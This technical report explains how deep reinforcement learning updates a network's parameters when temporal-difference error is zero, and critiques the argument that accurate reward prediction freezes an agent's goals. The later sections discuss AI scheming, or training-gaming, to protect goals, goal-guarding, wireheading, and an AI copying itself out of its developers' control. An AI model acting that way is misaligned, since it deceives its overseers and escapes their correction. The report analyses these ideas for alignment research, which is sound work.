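# How deep reinforcement learning changes a network's parameters when temporal-difference error is zero

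## Value networks, temporal-difference error and the training update

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score called the reward. In deep reinforcement learning, the agent is a neural network, a function with thousands to billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training makes many small changes to these parameters. Many methods compute part of each change from temporal-difference (TD) error, the gap between the future reward the network predicted and a better estimate available one step later.

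AI alignment is the field that studies whether AI systems pursue what their designers intend. One argument in the field is that when an agent predicts its reward accurately, it makes no TD error, so training stops changing it and its learned goals stay fixed. This report calls it the freezing argument. Judging it requires knowing exactly which parts of a training step TD error multiplies.

### States, rewards and values

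Most of the terms can be defined using cliffworld, a toy problem in Jensen's *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023). The agent starts in the lower left corner of a small grid and moves one square at a time. It receives a reward, r, of −1 for each ordinary step, −100 for walking off the cliff, and +50 for reaching the goal square. The episode ends at the cliff or the goal, and a new one begins. The state, s, is the square the agent occupies. In other problems, the state is whatever information about the present is relevant to what happens next, such as a board position or the text of a conversation so far. The action, a, is the agent's move, and its policy, π(a|s), gives the probability of each action in each state.

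Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 now if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the shorter route has a slightly higher value. With γ = 0, only the next reward counts. Jensen also interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the episode ends at any given step.

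The value function V(s) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from state s onward if it follows its policy. Unlike the reward in s, V(s) depends on how the agent behaves. In Jensen's simulations, the squares beside the cliff have low value under a random policy, because the agent often falls off, and high value under the best policy, which always reaches the goal, even though the rewards are the same. A related function, Q(s,a), gives the expected total when the agent first takes action a in s and then follows its policy.

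An agent does not know these true values, so it has to estimate them. From here on, V(s) and Q(s,a) mean the network's estimates. Some agents take the action with the highest Q. Others have two parts, an actor and a critic. *TD or not TD* (2018) uses the usual definitions, in which the actor is the policy and the critic estimates value. Training makes an action more likely if it turns out better than the critic's estimate, and less likely if it turns out worse. The difference between the outcome and the estimate is the advantage, A.

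### One update in a table

Suppose the agent moves from state s to state s′ and receives r. It now has a slightly better-informed estimate of what s was worth, namely the reward it just saw plus the discounted estimate for where it landed. The TD error is the difference between that and the old estimate:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The first two terms together are the target. Because the target contains one of the agent's own estimates, researchers call the method bootstrapping.

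Suppose an ordinary step in cliffworld has r = −1 and γ = 0.9, and the current estimates are V(s) = 20 and V(s′) = 40. The target is −1 + 0.9 × 40 = 35, so δ = 15, which means the square was better than estimated. Because one step may be unrepresentative, the agent moves its estimate only a fraction of the way to 35, and the learning rate η sets that fraction. With η = 0.1, the new estimate is 20 + 0.1 × 15 = 21.5. If the old estimate had been 35, δ would have been 0 and the estimate would not have changed.

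In a small problem, the agent can keep its estimates in a table with one entry per state, or per state and action. Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, write out the table update in full, including the rule, which textbooks often leave implicit, that every entry except the one just visited keeps its old value. The intuition behind the freezing argument is therefore correct for a table, because a zero error changes nothing and a nonzero error changes only the visited entry.

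### The same update in a network

There are far too many possible chess positions or camera images to store a value for each in a table, so a network computes V(s) from a description of the state s. All states share the network's parameters, θ, so updating θ for one state generally changes the value estimates for others.

To raise V(s), training needs to know which parameters to move and in which direction. The gradient ∇V(s) holds this information. It is a list with one number per parameter, and each number gives the rate at which V(s) would rise if that parameter rose. Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026), in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, state the resulting rule, which in the present notation reads:

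θ ← θ + ηδ∇V(s)

If δ is zero, the step is zero for every parameter, however large the gradient.

The rule is called "semi-gradient" because the update treats the target as a fixed number, even though the target also depends on θ through V(s′). Settai and colleagues point out that, as a result, the average update need not be the downhill direction of any fixed quantity, so learning can oscillate or diverge even without random noise.

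This can happen with only two parameters. Suppose the network represents s by the features (1, 2) and s′ by (0, 5), and computes a state's value by multiplying each feature by its parameter and adding the results. With θ = (4, 8), V(s) = 20 and V(s′) = 40, as before, so δ is again 15. The gradient is the feature list (1, 2), so the update adds 0.1 × 15 × (1, 2) and produces θ = (5.5, 11). V(s) rises to 27.5, a bigger change than in the table. But V(s′) also rises, from 40 to 55, although the agent learned nothing about s′. The target therefore rises to 48.5, and the error grows from 15 to 21. If training repeats this one transition, the error grows by a factor of 1.4 every time.

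Rojas and Lee show that in linear models like this one, the prediction moves by the learning rate times δ times the squared length of the feature list (5 here). Deep networks have no such simple factor. Rojas and Lee measured the gap between the TD error and the actual movement of the prediction on a pendulum-balancing task and on the Atari game Breakout. The gap was larger in the more nonlinear networks and shrank as learning converged. We can therefore use δ to tell reliably whether this term moves the network, but not how far.

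To keep training stable, practical agents average the gradient over a batch of transitions, so that one unusual transition does not dominate the update. Many draw each batch at random from a replay buffer, a store of past transitions, so that the batch is not filled with similar, consecutive moments. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, presents replay as one of two stabilizing ideas behind the deep Q-network, an early and influential Atari-playing agent. The other is the target network, an older copy of the parameters that computes V(s′) and stays fixed for a while. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a closely related method, fitted value iteration, which fits each new estimate to targets computed from the previous one.

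In the two-parameter example, a frozen copy holds the target at 35, and the error halves with each step: 15, 7.5, 3.75. Freezing the copy does not stop the runaway growth, because by the time the copy is refreshed, V(s′) has reached 70 and the target jumps to 62. Training on the transitions out of s′ as well normally prevents this growth by pulling the estimate of V(s′) toward what actually happens there. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reviews counterexamples from the 1990s, which show that training can diverge when bootstrapping is combined with shared parameters and data from a different policy. Convergence guarantees for neural networks remain narrow. Settai and colleagues prove convergence for very wide two-layer networks with added noise and a penalty on large parameters, provided the noise and penalty stabilize the network more strongly than the moving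 target disturbs it.

### The full update of a modern agent

So far the update has had one term. A modern agent's update has several, and the designer chooses which to include. Written as a sum, the change in the parameters is roughly

Δθ = η [ A∇log π(a|s) + cδ∇V(s) − λθ − β∇KL + α∇H − κ∇L ]

where c, λ, β, α and κ are weights that set the strength of each term. Their purposes are as follows.

- The terms A∇log π(a|s) and cδ∇V(s) do the learning from reward: the first makes actions that beat expectations more likely, and the second corrects the value estimate.
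- Weight decay, −λθ, shrinks every parameter toward zero. verl's *训练配置参数与指标说明*, a Chinese-language guide to a widely used training framework, gives its purpose as preventing overfitting, the memorizing of quirks in the training data.
- The KL penalty, −β∇KL, holds the policy near a reference policy. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and in *Towards Native Intelligence* (2026), which trains a language model for telecommunications networks, the penalty is there to prevent drift from the model that supervised training produced.
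- The entropy bonus, α∇H, favors a policy that spreads its probability over several actions, so that the agent keeps exploring.
- Auxiliary losses, L, train the network on side tasks such as predicting the next observation, in the hope that this builds useful internal features.

Only the two terms in the first bullet contain a factor of δ or A, so they are zero when predictions are perfect. The other terms can still be nonzero.

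In the one-step actor-critic that *Yahtzee* (2026) trains on the dice game, the policy loss is the negative log-probability of the chosen action times the temporal-difference error δ, and the value loss is proportional to δ². Differentiating δ² leaves a factor of δ, so both gradients are zero when δ is zero. The entropy loss and the loss for an extra "shaping" output do not contain δ, so they can still change the parameters. *Self-Monitoring Benefits from Structural Integration* (2026) uses more losses of this kind. For an agent that chooses among three actions, it adds to the policy loss an entropy term with weight 0.01, next-observation prediction with weight 0.1, and two further self-monitoring losses with weight 0.05 each.

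Large agents follow the same pattern. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 15-million-parameter network that beat the two strongest human players of an online strategy game. Their loss has a policy term, a value term and an entropy bonus. They left out the KL penalty because they found training stable without it. The policy and value outputs share one body, so all the terms contribute to the updates of many of the same parameters. They also found that they could halve the computation in a training iteration by using only the samples with the largest advantages, positive or negative. This makes sense if samples with advantages near zero contribute little through the part of the update that scales with the error.

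Language models are often trained without a critic. The advantage of an answer is then its reward minus a baseline, commonly the average reward of several answers to the same prompt. If all the answers succeed, every advantage in the group is zero. What still changes the parameters then depends partly on the configured weight decay, KL penalty and entropy weight, which can vary even within a single project. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compared many such advantage formulas on coding and mathematics tasks. Two of its three training set-ups used a weight decay of 0.1 and no KL penalty, while the third used a weight decay of 0.01 and a KL weight of 0.001. The defaults listed in verl's *Config Explanation* include an entropy weight of zero, no KL loss and, for one of its two optimizer set-ups, a weight decay of 0.01.

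The formula omits two complications. First, a designer can subtract the KL penalty from the reward instead of adding it to the loss, and verl supports both. When the penalty is in the reward, it becomes part of what the agent predicts and affects the parameters through the advantage, so it belongs with the error-scaled terms. Second, Adam, the usual optimizer (the routine that turns gradients into steps), keeps running averages of past gradients, so its current step partly reflects errors from earlier batches.

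The extra terms can also change where training settles. Settai and colleagues treat the penalty on large parameters as a drift separate from the TD term, and the network settles where the penalty, the TD term and the noise balance. That point solves a modified problem, and its value estimates can differ from the true values. Settai and colleagues bound this difference.

### Parameters, estimates and goals

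According to the freezing argument, zero error means that the parameters stay fixed, which in turn means that the agent's goals stay fixed. These steps are easy to confuse because in everyday talk an agent's "values" can mean its value estimates or the things it cares about.

Any change in θ counts as a change in parameters, even if it does not change the network's predictions. For example, if a network multiplies its input by one parameter and then by another, doubling the first and halving the second leaves every prediction the same.

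Value estimates have changed if V(s) or Q(s,a) is different for some state, but the agent's behavior may stay the same. For example, if every Q-value in a state rises by 5, an agent that takes the action with the highest Q-value still makes the same choice. When the actor and critic are separate networks, the policy can also change while the critic stays the same.

What an agent pursues has changed when its behavior steers toward different outcomes, across many situations and around obstacles. Suppose a cliffworld agent starts to keep farther from the cliff. Its estimates for the squares along the edge have fallen and its route is longer, but it is still heading for the same goal square. It may have learned that it sometimes slips. If it instead began to walk to another square and stay there, passing up the reward of 50, we would be inclined to say it was pursuing something else. Its value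 estimates would have changed in both cases.

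## The argument that accurate reward prediction fixes an agent's goals

The freezing argument leads from an agent's predictions to its goals in four premises:

1. A capable agent predicts its reward accurately, so its TD error is zero.
2. Training changes the parameters only in proportion to TD error.
3. While the parameters stay the same, so do the value estimates.
4. The value estimates, or the parameters behind them, carry the agent's goals.

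If all four hold, an agent that has learned to predict its reward keeps the goals it has at that point, however long training continues.

Premise 3 holds because a network with the same parameters gives the same output for the same input. The others can all fail. Premise 1 fails when rewards are random, because random rewards produce errors even when the agent's predictions could not be better. Premise 2 is true of the two error-scaled terms of the update but false of the others, such as weight decay. Premise 4 needs care because the cliffworld agent's estimates changed but its goal did not, since it takes a longer route to the same square.

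I reconstructed this four-step argument from pieces supplied by writers on alignment. None of the works below defends the whole argument, and some of their authors expect the opposite of its conclusion.

### Local and global versions

In the local version of the argument, the agent fully predicts one situation but still makes errors in others. For example, a chess program might evaluate a familiar endgame perfectly while still learning its openings. According to the local version, its estimate for the endgame and any goal that depends on that estimate do not change. In the global version, TD error is zero on every training sample, so the agent has nothing left to learn from reward.

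The local version holds automatically for a table, because the error-scaled update changes only the visited entry. In a network, an update on one situation can also change the predictions for others. In the earlier two-parameter example, one update on s moved V(s′) from 40 to 55. If 40 had been correct, that update would have introduced an error of 15 in a situation the agent had fully predicted. The update was still proportional to a TD error, as premise 2 requires, but that error occurred at s. The local version therefore needs the extra assumption that updates on other situations do not affect the situation in question.

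The global version does not need that assumption, because no errors remain to cause such updates. It depends instead on the terms that do not contain δ. An experimenter could test it by training a network until its error vanished on all the data, continuing with weight decay switched on, and checking whether the estimates moved. That test would not measure interference, so to test the local version, the experimenter would have to pick out situations with zero error, train only on the others, and check whether the estimates for the first group changed.

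The local version is harder to satisfy because the terms without δ can make it fail too. It is also closer to ordinary training, where an agent usually masters some situations long before others.

### Learning from surprise

The idea that animals learn only from surprise predates deep learning. In the 1960s, the psychologist Leon Kamin taught rats to expect a shock after a noise, then added a light to the noise and kept giving the shock. The rats learned little fear of the light because the noise already predicted the shock, so the shock did not surprise them. *Learning to predict*, a textbook chapter, explains many such findings with simple reinforcement learning algorithms in which dopamine, a signaling chemical in the brain, provides the error.

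Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who studies motivation in the brain for clues to future AI, describes the best-known evidence for this role of dopamine in *Big picture of phasic dopamine* (2021). Wolfram Schultz recorded dopamine neurons in monkeys while giving them juice. Unexpected juice produced a burst of dopamine. Once the monkeys had learned that a flash of light preceded the juice, the burst came when the light flashed, and the juice no longer produced one. When Schultz showed the light but withheld the juice, dopamine fell below its baseline at the moment the juice was due.

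All of this matches TD error. It is also a reason for caution about premise 1, because the error at the light remained after the error at the juice disappeared. A monkey that cannot predict when the next flash will come has a positive error each time it does, however well it has learned the task.

During training, the response to the light grows faster than the response to the juice fades, which simple TD learning does not predict. Byrnes has since added a note that the post contains important errors, mostly about how the brain implements the scheme.

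The alignment side of the argument draws more on Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), where he disputes the common assumption that a highly capable trained agent will want reward above all else. Suppose a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. Each press triggers an update that strengthens the computations behind the behavior, such as recognizing trash and reaching for it. Later the robot figures out that the button causes these updates. Turner sees no reason why it would seize the button, since no past update strengthened an interest in it. The robot even has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would make the robot care about pressing buttons, and the trash would stay on the floor.

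Some theorems guarantee convergence to a reward-maximizing policy, but Turner replies that they require far more exploration than a real agent would attempt. If a drug on the other side of the world had high value, an algorithm that met the theorems' conditions would pass that value back through earlier states, one step at a time, until the agent set out to take the drug. But an agent that tried every action would soon destroy itself.

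If reward affects an agent only through updates, then a reward that causes no update has no effect on what the agent wants. This is the part of Turner's essay that the freezing argument can use, but Turner does not write that updates stop once the agent predicts its reward. The essay is about what updates produce in the agent, and a later note limits it to policy-gradient methods that do not plan with a model of the world. Turner also withdrew an early claim that reward in these methods reinforces the computations that came before it, because it is not generally true. The revised claim is that reward makes certain kinds of action more likely in certain kinds of situation.

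*Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (Byrnes, 2025) comes closer to premise 4. The essay is about "brain-like AGI", a hypothetical future actor-critic system that plans using a learned model of the world. Such a system would have two learning algorithms. One updates beliefs, as when someone learns that Kampala is the capital of Uganda. The other, TD learning or something similar, updates desires, as when someone tries a new activity, enjoys it and wants to do it again. The critic holds the desires in this design, so zero TD error would leave them unchanged, though the beliefs would continue to change.

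But Byrnes expects continued training to bring the system's desires ever closer to the reward function, including its mistakes. If human approval is part of the reward, the system may come to favor plans that force people to approve. Byrnes considers several ways to stop this process, such as setting the learning rate for desires to zero, but does not count on accurate prediction to stop it.

One mechanism in the essay does resemble local freezing. Byrnes offers it as a hypothesis about innate bodily reactions. Suppose the thought of a spider makes a person's heart race. The racing heart confirms the brain's prediction that spiders are alarming, so there is no prediction error, and the fear may survive thousands of encounters with harmless garden spiders. The error is zero because the prediction produces its own evidence, not because it describes the world accurately.

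### Action-conditioned TD error

The algorithm closest to the freezing argument is one that Turner and Michael Einhorn (2023) propose in *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*. They object that ordinary reinforcement learning does not freeze and can keep updating on one kind of reward without limit, until the policy puts nearly all its probability on a single action, a failure known as mode collapse.

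The main example is a bandit, a problem with one state and one decision. A model has to continue the phrase "We had a" with either "wedding", for a reward of 1, or "party", for a reward of 0.5. It has a score, called a logit, for each word. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their total. Both logits start at 0, so each word has a 50% chance.

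After each choice, the model adds the advantage to the chosen word's logit. The ordinary advantage here is the TD error, δ. Turner and Einhorn replace its last term, V(s), with the estimate for the action actually taken:

r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a)

They call this the action-conditioned TD error. The bandit ends after one word, so V(s′) is zero. All value estimates start at 0 and have a learning rate of 1, so each update sets the estimate to the latest reward. The table shows the same four choices under each rule.

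| Word chosen | Reward − V | Chance of "wedding" afterwards | Reward − Q | Chance of "wedding" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wedding | 1 − 0 = 1 | 73% | 1 − 0 = 1 | 73% |
| party | 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 | 82% | 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 | 62% |
| party | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 82% | 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 | 62% |
| wedding | 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 | 88% | 1 − 1 = 0 | 62% |

Under the ordinary rule, each time the model goes back to choosing "wedding" after choosing "party", the logit for "wedding" rises by another 0.5, and the chance of "wedding" approaches 100%. Under the new rule, both Q-values are exact once the model has tried each word, and the policy stops changing. Each final logit is the starting logit plus the reward.

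Turner and Einhorn make the general point that Q-functions give zero advantage and zero updates when they are self-consistent, meaning that each estimate equals the reward plus the discounted value of what follows. This is a simple case of the freezing argument, and it is correct for this bandit. But they present it as an improvement of their rule over the ordinary one, under which the same table never settles. The post is therefore poor support for the claim that existing agents freeze.

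Commenters disputed the diagnosis. One said that V swings between 1 and 0.5 because of the learning rate, and denied that these swings cause mode collapse. Turner replied that the new rule converges even with a constant learning rate, so the swings did cause the collapse in this example.

A short calculation supports the commenter. Let p be the chance of "wedding", and suppose V is always exactly the average reward, 0.5 + 0.5p. Choosing "wedding" then raises its logit by 0.5(1 − p), and choosing "party" lowers the logit for "party" by 0.5p. On average, the gap between the logits widens by p(1 − p) per choice, which is positive as long as the model sometimes picks each word. The policy collapses without any swings, because a single V cannot match two different rewards. Turner is still right that a separate baseline for each action fixes the problem. The calculation also matters for premise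 1, because the policy keeps changing even though the critic's estimate of V is exact.

Another commenter raised the problem of exploration, since a policy that updates greedily on limited experience can settle on a behavior too early. A third mentioned Q-Prop, an earlier method that also used an action-dependent baseline. Q-Prop includes a correction term that keeps the best policy the same. Turner and Einhorn omit such a term because they want training to end at a different policy.

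A commenter also objected to the goal of preventing collapse, because we want the policy to collapse when one option saves a life for +10 and the other is murder for −10. Starting from equal logits, the new rule would leave the chance of murder at about 1 in 500 million. In the commenter's milder example, shelving a box correctly gives +0.1 and possibly injuring a coworker gives −10, so the chance of the bad option would be about 1 in 24,000. That is far too high for a warehouse robot making thousands of choices a day. Turner replied to a similar objection that reward is a way to build decision-making and need not indicate what is best, so a sound line of reasoning does not need endless reinforcement.

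A finite update can still be very large. Turner and Einhorn imagine an agent that gets a reward of 10 for eating pizza and 100 for wireheading (seizing control of its own reward). They put the final probability of wireheading at 99.98%. Under the rule in the bandit example, the probability would be much closer to 100%, because the rewards alone separate the logits by 90.

Einhorn then tested both rules on a small three-layer transformer, the type of network behind language models. It played the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. The reward was 0.5 for cooperating twice in a row, 2 for defecting after cooperating, −0.74 for defecting twice in a row, and −1.76 for cooperating after defecting. The best strategy is to alternate between cooperating and defecting.

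With PPO, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, the network quickly learned to alternate almost all the time. With the action-conditioned rule, the average chance of alternating over 10 trials rose above 90% and then fell to about 70% over 10,000 epochs, or rounds of training. Individual trials were inconsistent, and in one the chance of alternating swung between roughly 40% and 90%. Based on the returns that Turner and Einhorn list for each strategy, the network would have settled near 42% if the bandit result had carried over. In a trial with different rewards, the probabilities drifted past the predicted values, and Turner and Einhorn suspected that the rule slowly pulls the policy toward choosing all strategies equally.

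The network avoided mode collapse but kept changing, and the experiment does not establish why. The Q-estimates may never have become exact. The results were also sensitive to implementation choices such as whitening, which rescales the advantages in each batch to a standard spread. Whitening alone undermines premise 2 because it magnifies small errors, so updates need not shrink as predictions improve.

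Turner and Einhorn warn that the method might not work for training large language models from human feedback, and that a drift toward uniform choice would be disappointing. Turner had not analyzed tables with several states in sequence, where updates might again be unlimited. Turner and Einhorn also hoped to compare the two rules on language models playing text adventures, but the models never learned to play.

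### Goal-guarding

*Scheming AIs* (Joe Carlsmith, 2023) examines a different argument that training can leave an agent's goals unchanged, which is easy to confuse with this one. It concerns a model that understands it is in training and has goals that extend beyond the current episode. The model expects training to change those goals if it scores badly, so it pursues high reward to protect them until it has the power to act on them. Carlsmith calls this training-gaming. The goal-guarding hypothesis is that this strategy preserves the goals well enough that the model would want the surviving goals promoted. In its extreme form, the crystallization hypothesis, the goals stop changing altogether. The reasoning is that the model already aims at high reward, so changing its aim could only lower its score, and training can improve only its skills.

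The freezing argument requires an agent to predict its reward accurately, while goal-guarding requires the reward to be high. Suppose a cliffworld agent always walks off the cliff and expects to. Its TD error is zero, so the freezing argument implies that its goals are fixed, but goal-guarding does not protect them because its reward is very low. Suppose instead that a training-gaming agent always takes the shortest route to the goal square, but its critic values the final step at 30 instead of 50. Its reward is as high as it can be, so the crystallization hypothesis applies. The freezing argument does not, because the TD error on the final step is 20 and the parameters change.

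Carlsmith doubts crystallization, partly because of a thought experiment. An altruist agrees to stack bricks in the desert for a million years in return for billions of dollars to spend on good causes. Throughout, a machine adjusts the altruist's brain, making what the altruist just did more likely when the stacking goes better than expected and less likely when it goes worse. Carlsmith thinks the altruist could well come to love good brickwork and hate bad brickwork, because values, habits and skills may be too entangled for training to change only the skills.

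The freezing argument implies that the machine would do nothing on any day when the stacking went exactly as expected. Carlsmith does not draw that conclusion, and it would be little comfort to someone whose performance varied and improved over a million years.

Carlsmith credits Katja Grace with the further objection that a model that games its training in order to make paperclips later would behave the same way, and earn the same reward, if it wanted staples instead. Its goal could therefore "float around", for example under the influence of regularization. The freezing argument has the same weakness, because zero TD error removes one influence on the parameters but doesn't stop others from changing them.

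### What would follow for alignment

If the freezing argument held, an agent would keep whatever goals it had when its predictions became accurate, good or bad, through any amount of further training on the same rewards. Developers would therefore have to check its goals early, while training still produced the prediction errors needed to correct them.

*A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (Turner, 2022) describes a hopeful scenario in which trainers reward an AI for approaching diamonds, so that it comes to value them while it is still simple. Later tasks, from mazes to chess, each end with a diamond, so every reward strengthens the same value. Eventually the AI understands its own training and takes steps to prevent changes that would make it care less about diamonds. Continued reinforcement and then the AI's own efforts preserve the value, but neither would be necessary with global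 freezing.

The comments on that story expose a problem with the optimistic reading of the freezing argument. One commenter pointed out that human trainers make mistakes and will sometimes reward the AI for approaching a convincing fake. Training then strengthens a tendency to seek things that look like diamonds more than a tendency to seek diamonds, because the first fits the reward better. A critic network that assigns value only to real diamonds will keep producing TD errors when fakes are rewarded, until it assigns value to the fakes as well. The updates therefore stop when the estimates match the reward the trainers actually gave. If the estimates are the agent's goals, freezing preserves the mistaken goal instead of the intended one.

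Early goals may also matter less in very large networks. Another commenter suggested that each update to such a network is so small that the order of training makes little difference, though the larger amount of training data could offset this.

Freezing would not make bad goals permanent either, since developers can bring the errors back by changing the reward. If reaching the goal square in cliffworld gave no reward, an agent expecting 50 would have an error of −50 on its next visit. Correction is harder for situations the agent has never entered, because its estimates there have not yet been tested against any reward. Byrnes (2025), in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, gives the example of people who avoid a highly addictive drug because they do not want to become addicted. The drug would be rewarding, but they never take it, so the reward never changes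 what they want. An AI could protect its goals, good or bad, in the same way. It could also act on a mistaken estimate once, by copying itself out of its developers' control, and the correction would then come too late.

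## What it means for temporal-difference error to be zero

Accurate prediction does not guarantee zero TD error, though Premise 1 of the freezing argument assumes it does. An agent with exactly correct value estimates can still have an error on every step. Conversely, an agent's estimates can be badly wrong even when every error in its data is zero. Most modern agents also combine or rescale their errors before using them, so a sample whose own error is zero can still change the network.

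### Averages and individual samples

In the earlier bandit, which pays 1 for one action and 0.5 for the other, the correct value is 0.75 if the agent chooses them equally often. When the critic's estimate is 0.75, the error is +0.25 after the better action and −0.25 after the worse one, so it averages zero but is never zero. The critic is then at a fixed point, a parameter setting at which the average update is zero. Single updates still move the estimate away from 0.75, and in a network many such changes can add up to drift.

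As the earlier calculation for this bandit showed, the policy keeps shifting toward the better action. At even odds, each action's log-probability changes at a rate of 0.5 with the difference between the two logits, so the average gradient on that difference is 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.125. Once the probability of the better action reaches 60%, the correct value is 0.8, and the average error of a critic still at 0.75 is no longer zero. Only an action-conditioned error, like Turner and Einhorn's, would be zero throughout.

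*High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation* (Schulman, Moritz and colleagues, 2015) shows that, with a correct critic, the TD error following an action equals that action's advantage on average. The error can therefore average zero for each action the agent takes in a given state only if those actions are equally good. This condition is met by an agent that always takes the same action in that state, however bad the action is, and by one that chooses only among equally good actions.

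Random outcomes produce errors even when the critic is perfect. Suppose a language model solves a certain problem half the time and receives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A perfect critic predicts 0.5 before the first word, so the result differs from the prediction by 0.5 either way. *EVPO* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates this sampling noise from the critic's own mistakes and finds that the mistakes can be large too. When the researchers trained a language model on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, the critic predicted results worse than a constant would have for about the first 150 training steps. Their method ignores the critic whenever its predictions are worse than simply using the batch's average result. The model's best success rate was 60% with this method and 31% with standard PPO.

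### Errors that cancel across a batch

People who train networks often monitor the average TD error of a batch. This average can be zero when positive errors in some states balance negative errors in others. The parameter update depends on the sum of each error times its own gradient, which can still be far from zero.

Rojas and Lee distinguish two forms of temporal-difference error. The explicit error is the usual quantity, the target minus the prediction. The implicit error is the change in the prediction during an update, divided by the learning rate. The two are equal for a table updated one entry at a time.

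In a linear model, the implicit error is the explicit error times the squared length of the feature vector. In the two-parameter example, that squared length is 5, so an explicit error of 15 gives an implicit error of 75.

Batches complicate the relation because each sample also moves the predictions for the others. Rojas and Lee show that the two batch averages agree if every sample's features have an average dot product (multiply matching values and add) of 1 with the features of the whole batch, itself included. They also call this condition necessary, but the averages can agree by coincidence without it. Even a table fails to meet the condition, because in a batch of 32 different entries, each has a dot product of 1 with itself and 0 with the rest, for an average of 1/32.

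If two states have features (1, 0) and (0, 2) and errors of +1 and −1, the average explicit error is zero. But the update raises the first prediction by 0.5η and lowers the second by 2η, so the average implicit error is −0.75. An average explicit error of zero therefore doesn't show that training has nothing left to correct.

Rojas and Lee's finding that the gap is larger in more nonlinear networks comes from two comparisons, with four runs per network. On the pendulum task, they compared a linear model trained on one sample at a time with a network of two hidden layers trained on batches of 32. Because both the model and the batching changed, we can't determine how much each contributed. On Breakout, both networks had the same five layers and were trained on batches, but one had 0.4 million parameters and the other 6.7 million, so "more nonlinear" there means having wider layers.

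The gap shrank as learning converged, but this does not establish premise 1. For a linear model and a single sample, the gap is proportional to δ, so we would expect it to shrink if the errors were shrinking. But it would also shrink if the two errors approached each other at some level above zero, or if errors in different states increasingly cancelled in the average. Their mathematical results do not settle the matter, because convergence there means that both errors are already zero, which leaves open whether training reaches that point. They also note that the solution may be suboptimal. Finally, the Breakout networks trained on the value loss alone, using the Adam optimizer's default settings, which include no weight decay. The experiment therefore does not show whether parameters stay still when an agent's loss has other terms.

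Some agents keep a running estimate of their average reward and correct it with the TD error. Rojas and Lee found that on Breakout, using explicit errors could make this estimate diverge, because the difference between the explicit and implicit errors accumulated from one update to the next. Switching to implicit errors reduced the problem.

### Later errors and older targets

PPO and many related algorithms build the advantage from several TD errors. In the method that Schulman and colleagues introduced, generalized advantage estimation, the advantage at step t is

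A = δₜ + γλδₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

where λ is a number between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, only the error at step t counts. With λ = 1, the sum collapses to the discounted reward the agent actually received minus V(s).

Suppose the error is 0 in one cliffworld square, 10 in the next, and 0 after that. With γ = 0.9 and λ = 0.95, the advantage in the first square is 0.9 × 0.95 × 10 = 8.55, so the policy there changes. The critic's estimate usually changes too. *The 37 Implementation Details of Proximal Policy Optimization* (ICLR Blog Track, 2022), a guide to reproducing the official PPO code, shows that the critic's target is the old estimate plus the advantage, so here the target is 8.55 higher than the old estimate.

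This happens in a table, which has no shared parameters, so the local version of the freezing argument holds automatically only for tables trained on one-step errors. Even there, the first square's value stays unchanged only temporarily, because its error was zero relative to a wrong estimate of the second square's value. If the second square is worth 10 more than the agent thought, the first is worth 9 more, and one-step training will make that correction on a later visit, once the second estimate has risen.

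In long answers from language models, λ determines how much of an error at the end reaches the beginning. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (Qi, Zhou and Lee, 2026) points out that a fixed λ gives the final reward exponentially less weight in longer answers. With λ = 0.99 and γ = 1, the final error of a 1,000-token answer reaches the first token at about 1/23,000 of its size. The paper instead increases λ with the length of the answer, and with its preferred setting about 8% of the final error reaches the first token at any length.

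Temporal-difference error can also reach zero temporarily when a target network, a frozen copy of the main network, supplies the training targets. *The Role of Target Update Frequencies in Q-Learning* (2026) treats fitting the main network to these targets as an inner loop and replacing the frozen copy as an outer loop.

The inner loop can reduce every error against the copy to zero while the estimates are still far off. For example, a table starts with all estimates at 0, and square a is one step before square b, which is next to the goal. The step from b into the goal gives a reward of 50, so V(b) becomes 50. The target for a still uses the copy's old estimate of b, so V(a) becomes −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1. Every error against the copy is now zero. When the copy is refreshed, the target for a rises to −1 + 0.9 × 50 = 44, and a has an error of 45.

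*Target-Aligned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) refreshed the copy every 1,000 steps of play in its experiments on four simplified Atari games. Other agents move the copy gradually toward the current network. Rojas and Lee's agent moved it 0.5% of the way after each update, which would halve the gap in about 138 updates if the current network stayed fixed.

### Normalized advantages

Many PPO implementations normalize the advantages by subtracting the batch average and dividing by the standard deviation. Suppose a batch has four advantages, each equal to its one-step error: 0, 1, 1 and 2. Their average is 1 and their standard deviation is about 0.71, so the normalized advantages are about −1.41, 0, 0 and 1.41. Training then makes the action with zero error less likely and leaves alone the two actions with an error of 1, even though they turned out better than expected. The official PPO code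 normalizes each minibatch (a small portion of the batch) separately, so a sample's normalized advantage also depends on which other samples are in its minibatch. Bista warns that the average and standard deviation are noisy when minibatches are small.

Qi and colleagues note that subtracting the average can also turn a positive advantage negative. *Outcome-Balanced PPO and Policy-Induced Flow Rectification for Flow-Based VLA Policies* (2026), which trains robot-control policies, avoids this by rescaling positive and negative advantages separately, without shifting either.

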